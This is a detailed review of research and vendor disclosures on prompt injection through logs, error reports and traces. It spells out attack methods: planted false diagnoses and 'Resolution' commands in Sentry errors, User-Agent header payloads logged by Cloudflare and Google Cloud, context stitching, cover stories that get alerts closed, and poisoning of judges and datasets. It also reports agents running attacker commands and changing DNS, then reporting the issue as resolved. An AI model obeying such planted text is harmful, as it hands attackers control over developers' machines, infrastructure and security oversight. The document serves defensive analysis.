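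| Model | Hijack rate, active prompt | Influence rate, active prompt | Hijack rate, passive prompt | Dangerous commands on harmless logs, active prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
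| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The influence rate has to be interpreted alongside the last column. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs (18%) than on planted ones (15.6%), so its influence rate alone is not evidence that the planted text affected it. Its hijack rate is better evidence, because it issued the attacker's exact command in 14 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 31 of 160 attack trials and in none of the 50 harmless ones, so the planted text apparently did change its behaviour.

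Llama 3.3 issued dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials with harmless logs. Some of those logs reported resolved incidents and listed repairs engineers had already made, to test whether a model would repeat them. An agent that repeats such repairs can break a production system without any attacker.

Telling the models not to execute fixes reduced the hijack rate to below 2% for every model except Llama 3.3, and it stopped all dangerous commands on harmless logs. This is an easy and effective measure for a team that only wants a diagnosis, but it gives up automatic repair. It also works only if the model follows the instruction. Llama 3.3 still had the command tools and issued the planted command in 30% of trials.

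Six of the eight models issued at least one of the commands that would have run the attacker's code, but the two Claude models issued none of them under any prompt.

Models that identified an attack sometimes issued dangerous commands anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 identified an injection in 128 of 160 trials under the active prompt, the most of any model, but issued dangerous commands in 25. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting. Devstral 2 issued the permission change in one planted text in all five of its trials with that text, and explained that the logs documented the solution.

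The hijack rates may be somewhat low because the test program ended each conversation after the first dangerous command. If a model tried its own repair first, the trial didn't count as a hijack, even if the model would have tried the planted repair next. Shah also identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns, without checking how accurate the patterns were. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat all 160 trials as independent, although each text appears five times.

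### Detectors that missed the planted text

Several companies sell filters that scan a model's input for prompt injection. Pasquini and colleagues applied three detectors to every line of text that the system returned to the agent. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every planted text. DataSentinel, a detector from academic research, caught 15% of them. None of the three flagged a clean line.

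Shah got similar results with LogJack's 32 attack texts:

| Guardrail | Texts detected |
|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 1, the most obvious one |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0 |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | 1, plus a false alarm on a harmless log |
| Amazon Bedrock's guardrail | Not applicable, because it doesn't inspect tool results |

Amazon's guardrail is the most useful case for a team to check, because a filter that works well on chat messages may never receive the logs. The guardrails detected the same texts when Shah presented them without the log format. Shah concludes that timestamps, service names and error codes make a planted command look like routine operations text.

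Pasquini and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on what the planted text means. A false diagnosis recommends a repair instead of trying to replace the model's task, as a typical injection does. Both explanations could be right, since the texts Pasquini and colleagues planted also arrived inside log lines. Neither study varied the format and the wording independently.

Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its AI safety guardrails. A vendor may not treat such a bypass as a security flaw.

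A smaller test had a much better result. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) describes an assistant for security alerts with two layers of filtering. The first layer, which matches known patterns, caught 3 of 20 planted texts, and the second, which checks their meaning, caught 18. Eight of the 20 were direct orders to override the assistant's instructions, probably the easiest kind to recognise. That doesn't fully explain the result, because the second layer must also have caught at least ten of the other 12. Still, 20 texts are too few to show how well the filter would work on new ones.

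### Assistants that label and summarise security logs

Planted log text can help an attacker even if the model reading it has no tools. Many companies have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that looks for signs of intrusion, and its analysts increasingly use models to sort alerts and summarise logs. An attacker can try to make such a model overlook an attack by planting text in the logs, and the same web request can contain both that text and the evidence of the attack.

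Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with gpt-4o-mini. The model had to label each log as benign, suspicious or malicious, write a summary of it, or recommend a response. For every condition, they generated 120 logs of attacks and 80 harmless ones, and added planted text to one outsider-controlled field in each attack log. The text took one of four forms:

- a direct order to ignore previous instructions;
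- a false claim of authority, for example a note from a supposed SOC administrator;
- fake structure, such as a marker that appears to end the log, followed by a verdict;
- a fake encoding label in front of an ordinary sentence.

The experiments also used four defence modes. In the simplest, the model received the log fields as a plain list. In the second, the fields had tags, and the prompt told the model to treat their contents as untrusted data. The third added a keyword filter. The fourth kept the tags but replaced the filter with a restriction on the output, so the model could only choose from fixed labels or sentences.

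This table shows how often the attack worked with no defence and then with fixed outputs:

| Planted text | Labelling | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 0%, then 0% | 7%, then 0% | 9%, then 1% |
| False authority | 68%, then 33% | 49%, then 24% | 34%, then 20% |
| Fake structure | 17%, then 16% | 96%, then 38% | 39%, then 10% |
| Fake encoding | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |

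Summaries were the most vulnerable output. A label requires one decision from the model, but a summary also requires it to choose which facts to include and how strongly to phrase them. Pandey and Bhujang counted an attack as successful if the summary left out the attack, played it down, or accepted the planted verdict. They report that the summaries affected by fake structure never contained an explicit "benign" label, and warn that a monitor searching for that label would miss them. But their sample of such a summary contains the word, so their count of explicit labels may be too low.

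Adding defences didn't always improve protection. For attacks that used false claims of authority, tags cut the share that the model labelled benign from 68% to 15%. Adding the keyword filter brought the share to 22%, a change within the margin of error, but adding fixed outputs raised it to 33%. Restricting the output doesn't stop a false claim from influencing which label the model chooses.

Across all tasks and texts, the average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed outputs. Excluding the fake encoding, which never worked, the averages would be about 35% and 16%. The fake encoding was an ordinary sentence with a misleading label in front, so its failure doesn't show how the model would treat text that really was encoded.

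Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple program, based on earlier research, to imitate the model. It predicted that direct orders would make 92% of attacks look benign in the undefended labelling task, but the real rate was 0%. Simulated models are a poor substitute for testing real ones, even when the simulation draws on published data.

Other researchers have found both higher and lower attack success rates. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced LogInject, a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, a fifth of them adversarial. They tested three production models against attacks with four goals: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the model's output. The average success rate was 83.4%, and the highest was 88.2%.

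Researchers also split planted text across several log entries, a technique they call Context Stitching. A filter that checks one entry at a time finds only harmless fragments, but the model reads the entries together and can combine them. This worked in 76.4% of cases. AI traces seem well suited to the technique, since one conversation can leave an outsider's text in many spans that a model later reads as one input. To catch the planted text, a filter would have to examine the complete input after the application assembles it.

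Combining input filtering, a stricter prompt and output checks cut the attack success rate by 90.4%, to 8.4%. These figures fit a starting rate of about 88%, so they probably describe the most vulnerable case, not the average. An attacker who can send thousands of requests would still get many texts through.

The attacker's goal may explain some of the differences between studies. In a paper on the website of the digital forensics organisation DFRWS, Kim, Kim and Min used GPT-4o to sort digital evidence. The model gave the attacker's chosen label in 31.3% of cases overall. Planted text made normal evidence look suspicious in 54.1% of cases, which would help an attacker who wants to flood analysts with false alarms. It made suspicious evidence look normal, as an intruder trying to stay hidden would want, in only 8.5%.

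A prompt telling the model to treat the evidence as untrusted data cut the overall rate to 0.6% without changing accuracy on clean evidence. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, the rate still averaged 17.3% with a similar instruction and tags. A team therefore can't assume that such a prompt will protect its own model and task equally well.

*The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, tested a summariser that searches for relevant log entries before it answers. In 2,250 runs across five open models and nine conditions, planted text in a security log produced 362 confirmed breaches, a rate of 16.1%.

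Most of these experiments started with text already in the log. In a real company, the logging pipeline might shorten the text, change its format or drop the field before any model reads it. For *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour of Salesforce traced which attacker-controlled fields survive in a production security system and influence the agents connected to it. The poster also covers outcomes that the other studies largely ignore, such as planted text leading agents into decoy investigations or preventing them from reaching any conclusion. Its abstract gives no success rates.

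### Gemini 4 and an attacker who retries

In November 2026, Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested Gemini 4, the newest model in these experiments, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. Canale simulated a large company's computer systems, with attacks hidden among ordinary activity. The models examined alerts and could close those they judged benign, and no analyst would see the closed alerts. The prompt told the models to treat every field as untrusted data.

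Fixed strings that looked like instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions" or a fake tool call, had almost no effect. Flash-lite closed one case because of them and Gemini 4 closed none.

Canale then used another model as an adaptive attacker. It wrote a cover story in fields that an intruder would already control, such as the command line of their own program or the justification for an access request. After receiving the verdict, it could try again. A typical story presented a debugging tool as part of an urgent repair that the operations team had authorised.

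| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks closed with no planted text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Other attacks closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Other attacks closed after all attempts | 56% (up to eight) | 17% (up to four) |

A cover story contains false information but no instructions. Warning the model to treat log fields as data doesn't help much, because the model can follow that warning and still rely on a false statement about an authorised repair. It has to check whether the statement is true, which may require records that the attacker can't write to.

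The first-attempt figures are probably more realistic than those after several attempts, because a real intruder rarely sees whether a model has closed an alert. But Gemini 4's 17% is only four of 24 cases, so another set of cases could produce a noticeably different rate.

Flash-lite wrongly closed 19 attacks when there was no planted text (first row of the table). That is about three times as many as the cover stories added at the first attempt, so for a weak model, ordinary mistakes can be a bigger problem than manipulation.

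Canale also tested a fixed rule outside the model that accepted its decision to close an alert only if the model's reported confidence was at least 0.9 and a separately calculated risk score was below 0.9. Under this rule, the attacker's final success rate fell from 17% to 8% for Gemini 4 and from 56% to 30% for flash-lite. In a complete detection system with several sources of alerts, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

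### Why blunt orders work in some tests

Direct orders failed against GPT-4o in the AIOpsDoom experiments and almost always failed in Canale's. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiments, they never worked in the labelling task but occasionally affected gpt-4o-mini's summaries, with a peak of 15% when the keyword filter was on.

Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *NetInjectBench*. They gave a model a network operations task and a ticket, alert, log or similar document containing planted text, then had it choose one tool. The model made an unsafe choice in 67.5% of trials when the text bluntly told it to ignore policy, skip approval or apply a configuration change at once, and in 97.5% when the text was more plausible, such as a false approval, emergency or runbook update.

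The difference most likely comes from the models. Shayoni and colleagues used three open models with only seven or eight billion parameters. These are much smaller than the leading commercial systems and probably less thoroughly trained to resist familiar injection phrases. Even among these three, the overall rate ranged from about 59% for Llama 3.1 to 96% for Qwen2.5.

The task may also have mattered. When a SOC model is given the instruction "classify this as benign", the same log entry can contain evidence of an attack that contradicts it. In *NetInjectBench*, the model was already working on a network problem, and the planted text named an action that one of its tools could perform, so a blunt instruction partly resembled a repair recommendation. The studies classed quite different texts as direct instructions, and none tested the same set on both small and large models.

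Despite these differences, plausible text worked better than blunt instructions in all of these studies. False diagnoses beat standard phrases in the AIOpsDoom experiments, and false authority claims beat direct orders in every task that Pandey and Bhujang tested without defences. Canale's cover stories beat fixed instructions. Shayoni and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they used the same models, tools and scoring for both kinds of text. When they added a safety prompt, the success rate of blunt texts fell to 13%, but plausible ones still worked in 38% of trials.

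A team that tests its agent only with "ignore previous instructions" may get a falsely reassuring result. The test texts should include believable causes, repairs and approvals that suit the agent's job.

### Comparing the success rates

| Study | Models | What the model could do | What counted as success | Rate without added defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Read telemetry, run shell commands, submit a repair | The repair matched the attacker's | 90% |
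| Shah | Eight, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 | Read logs, issue cloud and shell commands | The first dangerous command was the planted one | 0% to 86.2% |
| Shayoni and colleagues | Three small open models | Choose one simulated tool | The choice was unsafe | 82.5% |
| Karanjai and colleagues | Three production models | Analyse security logs | The attacker reached one of four goals | 83.4% |
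| Pandey and Bhujang | gpt-4o-mini | Label, summarise or advise | The output hid or played down an attack | 26.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | Label evidence | The label was the attacker's choice | 31.3% |
| Canale | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, Gemini 4 | Close alerts | A cover story got an alert closed at the first attempt | 22% and 17% |

Three of these studies tested GPT-4o, and the attacks succeeded 96%, 52.5% and 31.3% of the time. The model versions may have differed, but the setups probably account for most of the difference in results. Pasquini and colleagues counted an attack as successful even if the model only recommended a repair equivalent to the attacker's, while Shah required it to issue the exact command. The AIOpsDoom attack also caused the errors that its planted text explained and could leave many copies of that text in the telemetry, whereas some of the texts in LogJack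 are deliberately obvious. Kim and colleagues gave the model a labelling task in which the attacker rarely achieved one of two goals.

The 90% figure is also a poor estimate for current agents because Pasquini and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. More recent results are lower but not reassuring. In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command in LogJack, though the planted text apparently still led it to issue other commands. Gemini 4 ignored instruction-like strings in November but accepted some cover stories. Newer models seem better at rejecting instructions in logs but still have difficulty with plausible false claims.

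Attacks with similar success rates can also cause very different damage. A successful attack on the summariser that Pandey and Bhujang tested could delay the response to an intrusion, while one on an AIOpsDoom agent could install the attacker's software. Shah describes the LogJack results as an upper limit for agents with narrower tools, such as read-only tools.

Researchers from the company Tenet have since targeted commercial agents in their normal configuration, which neither AIOpsDoom nor LogJack did. According to SC Media, they planted error logs that misled agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. The next section covers attacks of this kind.

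## Demonstrated attacks on commercial monitoring products

Researchers at the security companies Tenable and Tenet Security have attacked AI assistants by planting text in the records of widely used monitoring products. Tenable got Google Cloud's assistant to show users a phishing link, a problem Google fixed in March 2025. In summer 2026, Tenet made coding agents run its commands by sending false error reports to Sentry, and got an agent to redirect a domain by sending a request that Cloudflare blocked and logged. Sentry reportedly believes it cannot defend against the attack from its side.

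### A phishing link in a log summary

Gemini Cloud Assist helps Google Cloud customers understand their logs. Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports that the company's researchers noticed the assistant read raw log entries, not only their metadata, and tested whether an outsider could exploit this.

The researchers set up a mock victim with a Cloud Function, a small program that Google runs for a customer, and sent the function a web request with instructions for Gemini in the User-Agent header. Google Cloud logged the header. The planted text began with characters that closed the brackets around the log entry, so that Gemini would read the rest as separate from the entry. When the mock victim pressed "Explain this log entry", Gemini's summary included the attacker's message and a phishing link.

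The assistant could also find the planted entry without the victim selecting it, because general questions, such as why an app failed for some users, could make it search the logs. The interface hid the planted text unless the user expanded "Additional prompt details", so most people would have seen a link from Google's assistant with no sign of where it came from.

Tenable demonstrated only the phishing link. It argued that it "should be possible" for an attacker to have Gemini look up the victim's public cloud assets or permission mistakes and put the results into a link, because the assistant had access to that information. The attacker needed no account and could have sent the same header to many public services at once.

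Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw as medium severity. Tenable reported it on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Log summaries now show web addresses as plain text instead of clickable links.

Like the fix for GrafanaGhost, this one changes only what the user sees. Planted text can still reach the model and cause it to give a false explanation of an error. The fix works reasonably well against the attack Tenable demonstrated, which needed someone to click a disguised link. It wouldn't help with an agent that can run commands, because such an agent can do harm without showing the user anything.

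### Why some ingestion keys are public

When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, the browser has to report the error itself. It needs a credential to do so, and the visitor can read any credential in the page. Sentry's credential, called a Data Source Name (DSN), combines the server's address, a project number and a public key.

Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says DSNs are safe to publish because they allow people only to submit new events, not to read anything. It acknowledges that anyone can send a customer events "with any information they want", but describes such abuse as rare. Sentry's *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* says a publicly visible key is not a vulnerability because it doesn't let anyone read, change or delete data.

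Datadog makes the same distinction with two kinds of key. Its *API and Application Keys* explains that API keys would be exposed in browser, mobile and TV apps, so those apps send data with "client tokens" instead.

This reasoning was sound when a false error could do little more than waste an engineer's time. It is weaker when an agent reads the errors and can act on them, because an outsider who is allowed to add records then has some influence over what the agent does.

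Rotating keys does little to help, as with Langfuse's browser key. Sentry's customers can block IP addresses and revoke keys, which helps against a flood of false errors, but an attack on an agent may need only one false error. Deleting keys that no application uses is still worthwhile. Datadog's client tokens, for example, stay active after their creator's account is deactivated. Customers can't restore a deleted token, so it makes sense to check first which apps depend on it.

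### Agentjacking: from a false error to a command

On 9 June 2026, Tenet published an attack on coding agents that it called Agentjacking. The Hacker News (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The attacker finds the target's DSN, for example in the code of its website.
2. The attacker uses it to send Sentry a false error. Sentry accepts the error because the key is valid.
3. The error's message and the names of its context fields contain Markdown that imitates Sentry's own layout. It includes a "Resolution" that recommends a command.
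4. A developer asks a coding agent to fix unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, which returns the false resolution in the same form as genuine guidance.
5. The agent runs the command on the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions.

In Tenet Security's attack, the command downloaded and ran a software package. Tenet's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) lists what such a package could reach, including cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code repositories.

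Because a DSN lets its holder write field names as well as values, the attacker could use both to imitate Sentry's layout.

Tenet stresses that every step is authorised. Sentry issued the key for sending errors, the developer connected the agent to Sentry and asked it to fix the errors, and the agent had permission to run commands. Each access check therefore gives the correct result, but none covers whether the person who wrote the "Resolution" should be able to choose a command for the developer's computer.

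The attack requires the agent to download an unfamiliar package and the package to send out the stolen data. A company could stop both steps by blocking unapproved outbound connections, as Tenet recommends. Tenet therefore overstates its case when it concludes that security tools such as firewalls and endpoint monitoring miss the attack because there is "nothing malicious to detect".

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that the agents ran the command even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, argued in an interview with TechSpective (2026) that the agent treats the fix as the result of its own investigation, so it never applies the warning about outside data. This is plausible, but a model's behaviour alone can't confirm it.

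### What the 85% and the 2,388 count

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with valid DSNs that outsiders could use to send errors. Sentry tells its customers that these public keys are safe to publish. The count doesn't show how many of the organisations had connected an AI agent to Sentry, and those that hadn't were not exposed to this attack.

According to The Hacker News, Tenet measured the 85% success rate for injected errors in controlled tests against more than 100 organisations. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* instead applies the 100 figure to companies whose assistants executed the test code, including a Fortune 100 technology firm. It is therefore unclear whether 100 is the number of organisations Tenet tested or the number where the attack worked.

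These accounts don't give the number of trials or explain what counted as a failure. If Tenet left out cases where no agent opened the error, 85% is the chance that an agent runs the command once it has read the error. The chance of a successful attack on a company picked at random from the 2,388 would then be lower, probably by a lot.

Even so, the tests show that agents at real companies acted on a stranger's error report during ordinary use, which most academic experiments can't show. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* lists Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the agents affected.

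Tenet has a commercial interest in these results. SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the company launched its platform on 17 June, eight days after it published Agentjacking. The platform simulates an agent's likely next actions and intervenes if they look risky. This matches Tenet's claim that the agent's runtime, where it carries out its actions, is "the only place left to catch it". Sentry's documentation confirms the basic weakness, which is that anyone with a DSN can send any content, but the success rates depend on Tenet's word.

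### Ghostjacking: a blocked request that still reached the agent

Tenet presented a broader set of attacks, which it called Ghostjacking, at the security conference DEF CON 34 on 9 August 2026. The attack on Cloudflare required no key.

Cloudflare filters web traffic before it reaches a customer's site. An attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall will block, with planted text in the User-Agent header, and Cloudflare logs the header word for word. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the text looked like a security scanner's report of a problem with the site's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find a domain.

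An analyst then asks an agent to review the blocked requests. In the demonstration, a Cursor agent could read Cloudflare's data through one MCP connection and change settings through another. It changed the DNS records as the planted text suggested, which allowed the attacker to receive the site's web and email traffic. The agent then reported the issue as resolved.

The damage came from giving one agent both the outsider's text and permission to change DNS. Turning off the firewall rule would be the wrong response, because the rule protected the website as intended and other logs may record the same header even when nothing blocks the request.

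Tenet also tried the Cloudflare attack on Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, and SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes its result as "9 times out of 10". If that means exactly ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval would be wide, from about 55% to nearly 100%.

In Shah's LogJack experiments, the same model never issued the planted command. This doesn't contradict Tenet's result because Shah used a fixed set of texts and required an exact copy of the command, whereas Tenet wrote its text for one particular setup. Claude Code also adds its own instructions and tools to the model. A team can't infer from a model's good benchmark score that a product built on it will resist an attack designed for that product.

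Tenet found at least 48 organisations, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies, with a Cloudflare MCP setup that might be vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by describing half of the Fortune 500 as vulnerable, but the closest figures it gives are for product use. It reports that 42% of those companies run Cloudflare and 48% run Datadog, and using either product isn't enough to make the attack possible.

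### Datadog's client tokens and Sentry's Seer

The Datadog attack resembles Agentjacking. Tenet found more than 2,700 client tokens in the source of web pages and in response headers, including Content Security Policy headers. An attacker with a token can create a false log entry containing a command described as an urgent diagnostic step. In the demonstration, Claude Code read the entry when asked to check for errors, ran the command, and leaked cloud credentials and other secrets.

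Datadog designed these tokens for use in browsers, although press reports call them "leaked". The figure of 2,700, like the count of Sentry keys, counts the places that would accept a false record, not those where an agent reads the records.

The new Sentry attack added a second AI model to the attack chain: Seer, Sentry's own assistant for analysing errors. When Cursor queried Sentry's MCP server about an issue, Seer processed the false error and included the attacker's "resolution" in its analysis as its own finding. Cursor relied on the analysis and ran the attacker's package.

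Once Seer has repeated an attacker's advice, an agent has more difficulty treating it as untrusted. A careful agent might distrust error messages, which outsiders can write, but still trust advice from Sentry. The same problem can arise wherever one model summarises telemetry for another, unless the summary records which statements came from outside.

In another experiment, Tenet had one AI agent develop an attack on a second agent. The first agent learned more about what wording the target would accept from each refusal, until the attack worked. Tenet describes this as a controlled laboratory test with two separate sessions and memory switched off, so neither agent knew about the other.

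The result matters because an intruder usually can't see how a victim's agent responds, but can subscribe to the same commercial coding agent, refine the text against it in private and send the victim only the final version. The victim's instructions and permissions may differ from those the intruder tested with, which would make the attack less reliable.

PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests. The August reports by SC Media, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine cover Tenet's own demonstrations. They include no cases of criminal use or replication by other researchers, but they were published too soon after the talk to show whether either followed.

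### The vendors' replies

Tenet told Sentry about Agentjacking on 3 June 2026. Forkast, citing Tenet's account, reports that Sentry's leadership acknowledged the findings the same day but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry did turn on a global filter that blocks one payload string.

Such a filter can stop exact copies of a published attack, which is useful in the first days after disclosure, but an attacker can get around it by changing the wording. A broader filter would have difficulty separating attacks from real errors, because developers' error messages often contain commands and repair advice.

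Tenet also reported its findings to Cloudflare and Datadog in June. It told SC Media in a statement that everything fixable had been fixed before the talk, and that the platforms acknowledged they could not close the remaining problem "at their end". This is Tenet's summary of the vendors' position, and SC Media's report doesn't quote either company or describe a change to either product.

Anthropic did patch a flaw that Tenet presented in the same talk. A planted document, rather than telemetry, could make Claude Desktop send data past its network restrictions, because the network gateway accepted an access token from the attacker's environment. Anthropic could fix this because the gateway should have rejected the token, whereas the ingestion endpoint in the Sentry attack accepted input that Sentry had designed it to accept.

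### Who can fix what

Sternberg compares the situation with the early years of cloud computing, when providers and customers had not yet agreed which of them was responsible for which part of security. As he told TechSpective, Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent session after the data leaves its servers, and Anthropic doesn't know enough about each customer's business to secure every session. Each party can still change something:

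| Party | What it could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring platform | Mark records that arrived with a public key | Outsiders can still send believable errors |
| Provider of the MCP server | Keep recorded text separate from the platform's own advice | The model still reads the outsider's sentences |
| Agent maker | Require approval for commands and restrict network access by default | The agent can't know which packages a company trusts |
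| Customer | Decide which records an agent reads and what it may change | Less of the work is automatic |

Sentry's reported answer is convincing when it comes to receiving errors. A visitor could see any secret Sentry gave to the browser, so Sentry has no reliable way to tell a real browser error from an invented one.

The answer is less convincing for the later steps, because Sentry also provides the MCP server and Seer. The server could escape Markdown in recorded text so that an error message would not look like Sentry's guidance. Seer could mark which parts of its analysis rest on text submitted with a public key. These changes would remove Sentry's apparent endorsement from the attacker's text, but they would not stop a plain, believable false diagnosis, which has been enough to mislead agents in academic tests.

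An older copy of Sentry's *Security*, the MCP server's security notes, lists measures against prompt injection that check what an agent passes to the server's tools, such as web addresses. None covers the error text that the tools return, which suggests that the developers had a different danger in mind. The copy predates Agentjacking, and the current server may work differently.

Agent makers are better placed to prevent the final, harmful action, since every demonstrated attack on a coding agent ended with a command or a settings change. But a general rule against installing new packages would also block much normal development. Sternberg argues that telling a legitimate installation from a malicious one takes knowledge of the business that no AI lab has.

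Customers have that knowledge, and they can act without waiting for a vendor. Sternberg suggests starting by mapping where agents run, what data they read and how much of that data comes from outside the company.

Sentry already recommends, for other reasons, separate projects for an application's browser and server code, each with its own DSN. If a team connects its coding agent only to the server's project and keeps that DSN private, an outsider can no longer send the agent a complete false error. Tenet found some DSNs in public GitHub repositories, so the team should first search its published code for the server's DSN. Genuine server errors may still quote text from outsiders, and the agent won't see browser errors unless a developer copies them over.

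Cloudflare's customers have no equivalent step, because the attacker in that case only needed to send a web request. They instead have to make sure the agent that reviews blocked requests can't also change DNS records.

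## Traces reused by evaluators and in training data

A team can disconnect every agent that runs commands and still pass its customers' conversations to other models. Tracing platforms score and summarise recorded conversations, and help teams turn them into test sets and training examples. The models involved usually can't change a server's settings, but a false score or a bad example can affect later versions of the product.

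### How platforms reuse conversations

Langfuse's *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes automatic scoring, in which a team writes a prompt containing a scoring guide and variables such as `{{input}}` and `{{output}}`. A rule selects observations as they arrive. Langfuse then fills in the variables with the recorded text and sends the prompt to a judge model, which returns a number, a label or a true/false verdict, along with its reasoning. Langfuse also records each judge run as a new trace. That trace contains a second copy of any sentence an attacker planted in the scored text, and engineers may mistake the trace for internal data.

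LangChain's LangSmith has automation rules that combine a filter, a sampling rate and an action. A rule can add a trace's input and output to a dataset, or add a whole conversation once it has been idle for a while (10 minutes by default). It can also send conversations to an annotation queue for people to review. Datadog's *Automation Rules* describes the same two destinations. Teams can use the datasets to test new versions, supply sample conversations for a prompt, or fine-tune a model.

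LangSmith also has two assistants that read traces. One answers questions such as whether a customer seemed frustrated. According to LangChain's *LangSmith Chat*, this assistant can also create datasets, add examples to them, and change a prompt directly on the prompt-editing page.

The other assistant, Engine, looks for recurring faults in a team's AI product and proposes code fixes, new prompts, evaluators and test examples. LangChain's *New in LangSmith Engine* reports that Engine has scanned more than 60 million traces. Palash Shah's *How We Built LangSmith Engine, Our Agent for Improving Agents* (2026) explains that a small model first screens trace outlines, which show roles, tool names and lengths but no text. Other models then read suspicious traces in full. Engine prioritizes traces with feedback, including users' thumbs up or down, so an attacker may be able to make it more likely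 to read a planted sentence by rating the reply.

LangChain's *LangSmith Engine security* lists "prompt injection via trace content" as a risk, and the main safeguard is human review. Engine can't merge its own code changes, and a proposed prompt has no effect until an authorised user applies it. However, Engine also keeps notes about the product, which it updates itself and rereads on later scans. Users can edit these notes, but LangChain doesn't describe any approval step before Engine writes to them. A false statement in the notes could therefore affect many later scans, though no experiment has shown this.

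### One sentence, from the chat to the next model

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant for a refund that the rules don't allow, and the assistant agrees. The customer's message also claims that the shop's quality team has already checked this kind of reply and found it correct.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The tracing library stores the message and the reply | Documented, if content capture is on |
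| Scoring | A rule puts both into the judge's prompt | Documented by Langfuse |
| False score | The judge believes the claim and gives the reply a high score | Experiments show that planted text can mislead judges |
| Selection | A rule adds highly rated conversations to a dataset | The feature is documented; its use in an attack is inference |
| Changed prompt | The team uses the conversation as a sample in the prompt, or has a model rewrite the prompt to get similar replies | Experiments show that fake feedback can worsen a prompt, but not through a judge's false score |
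| Training | The team fine-tunes its next model on the dataset | Experiments show that poisoned data can change a model, but with many examples |

None of the experiments in this section used production traces, and none followed a sentence through the whole chain.

The attacker can probably affect other customers most quickly if the conversation is used as a sample, because the application then sends it to the model with every request.

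If one LangSmith rule both adds traces to a dataset and runs an evaluator, it adds them before the evaluator has scored them, so a team that wants only well-scored examples needs a second rule that filters by score. Rules for whole conversations can also let in more than the team expects, because most filters in LangSmith's filter builder match a conversation if any single trace in it matches.

An attacker could also try to make good replies look bad. If a judge gave low scores to replies that correctly refused refunds, LangChain's Engine might treat the refusals as a fault and propose a more lenient prompt. This is also an inference, and a person would still have to accept the change.

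### Experiments on misleading a judge

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested prompt injection against five judge models on four tasks, using 200 samples per model. An attack that searched for effective wording worked best against four of the models, succeeding up to 73.8% of the time. Against the small Llama-3.2-3B, a plain order to ignore the instructions and output a score worked slightly better (60.1% versus 58.2%).

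Attacks on the judge's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, were considerably more effective than attacks through user content. On tracing platforms, outsiders normally control only the content, so they are limited to the less effective attack unless a team puts recorded text into the system prompt.

A judge can also go wrong without receiving any instruction. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the agents' stated reasoning in 800 records of web tasks, leaving their actions and the screenshots unchanged. In one case, an agent had clicked on 31 March instead of 30 March. The rewritten reasoning claimed that the agent had selected the correct date, and the judge changed its verdict from failure to success.

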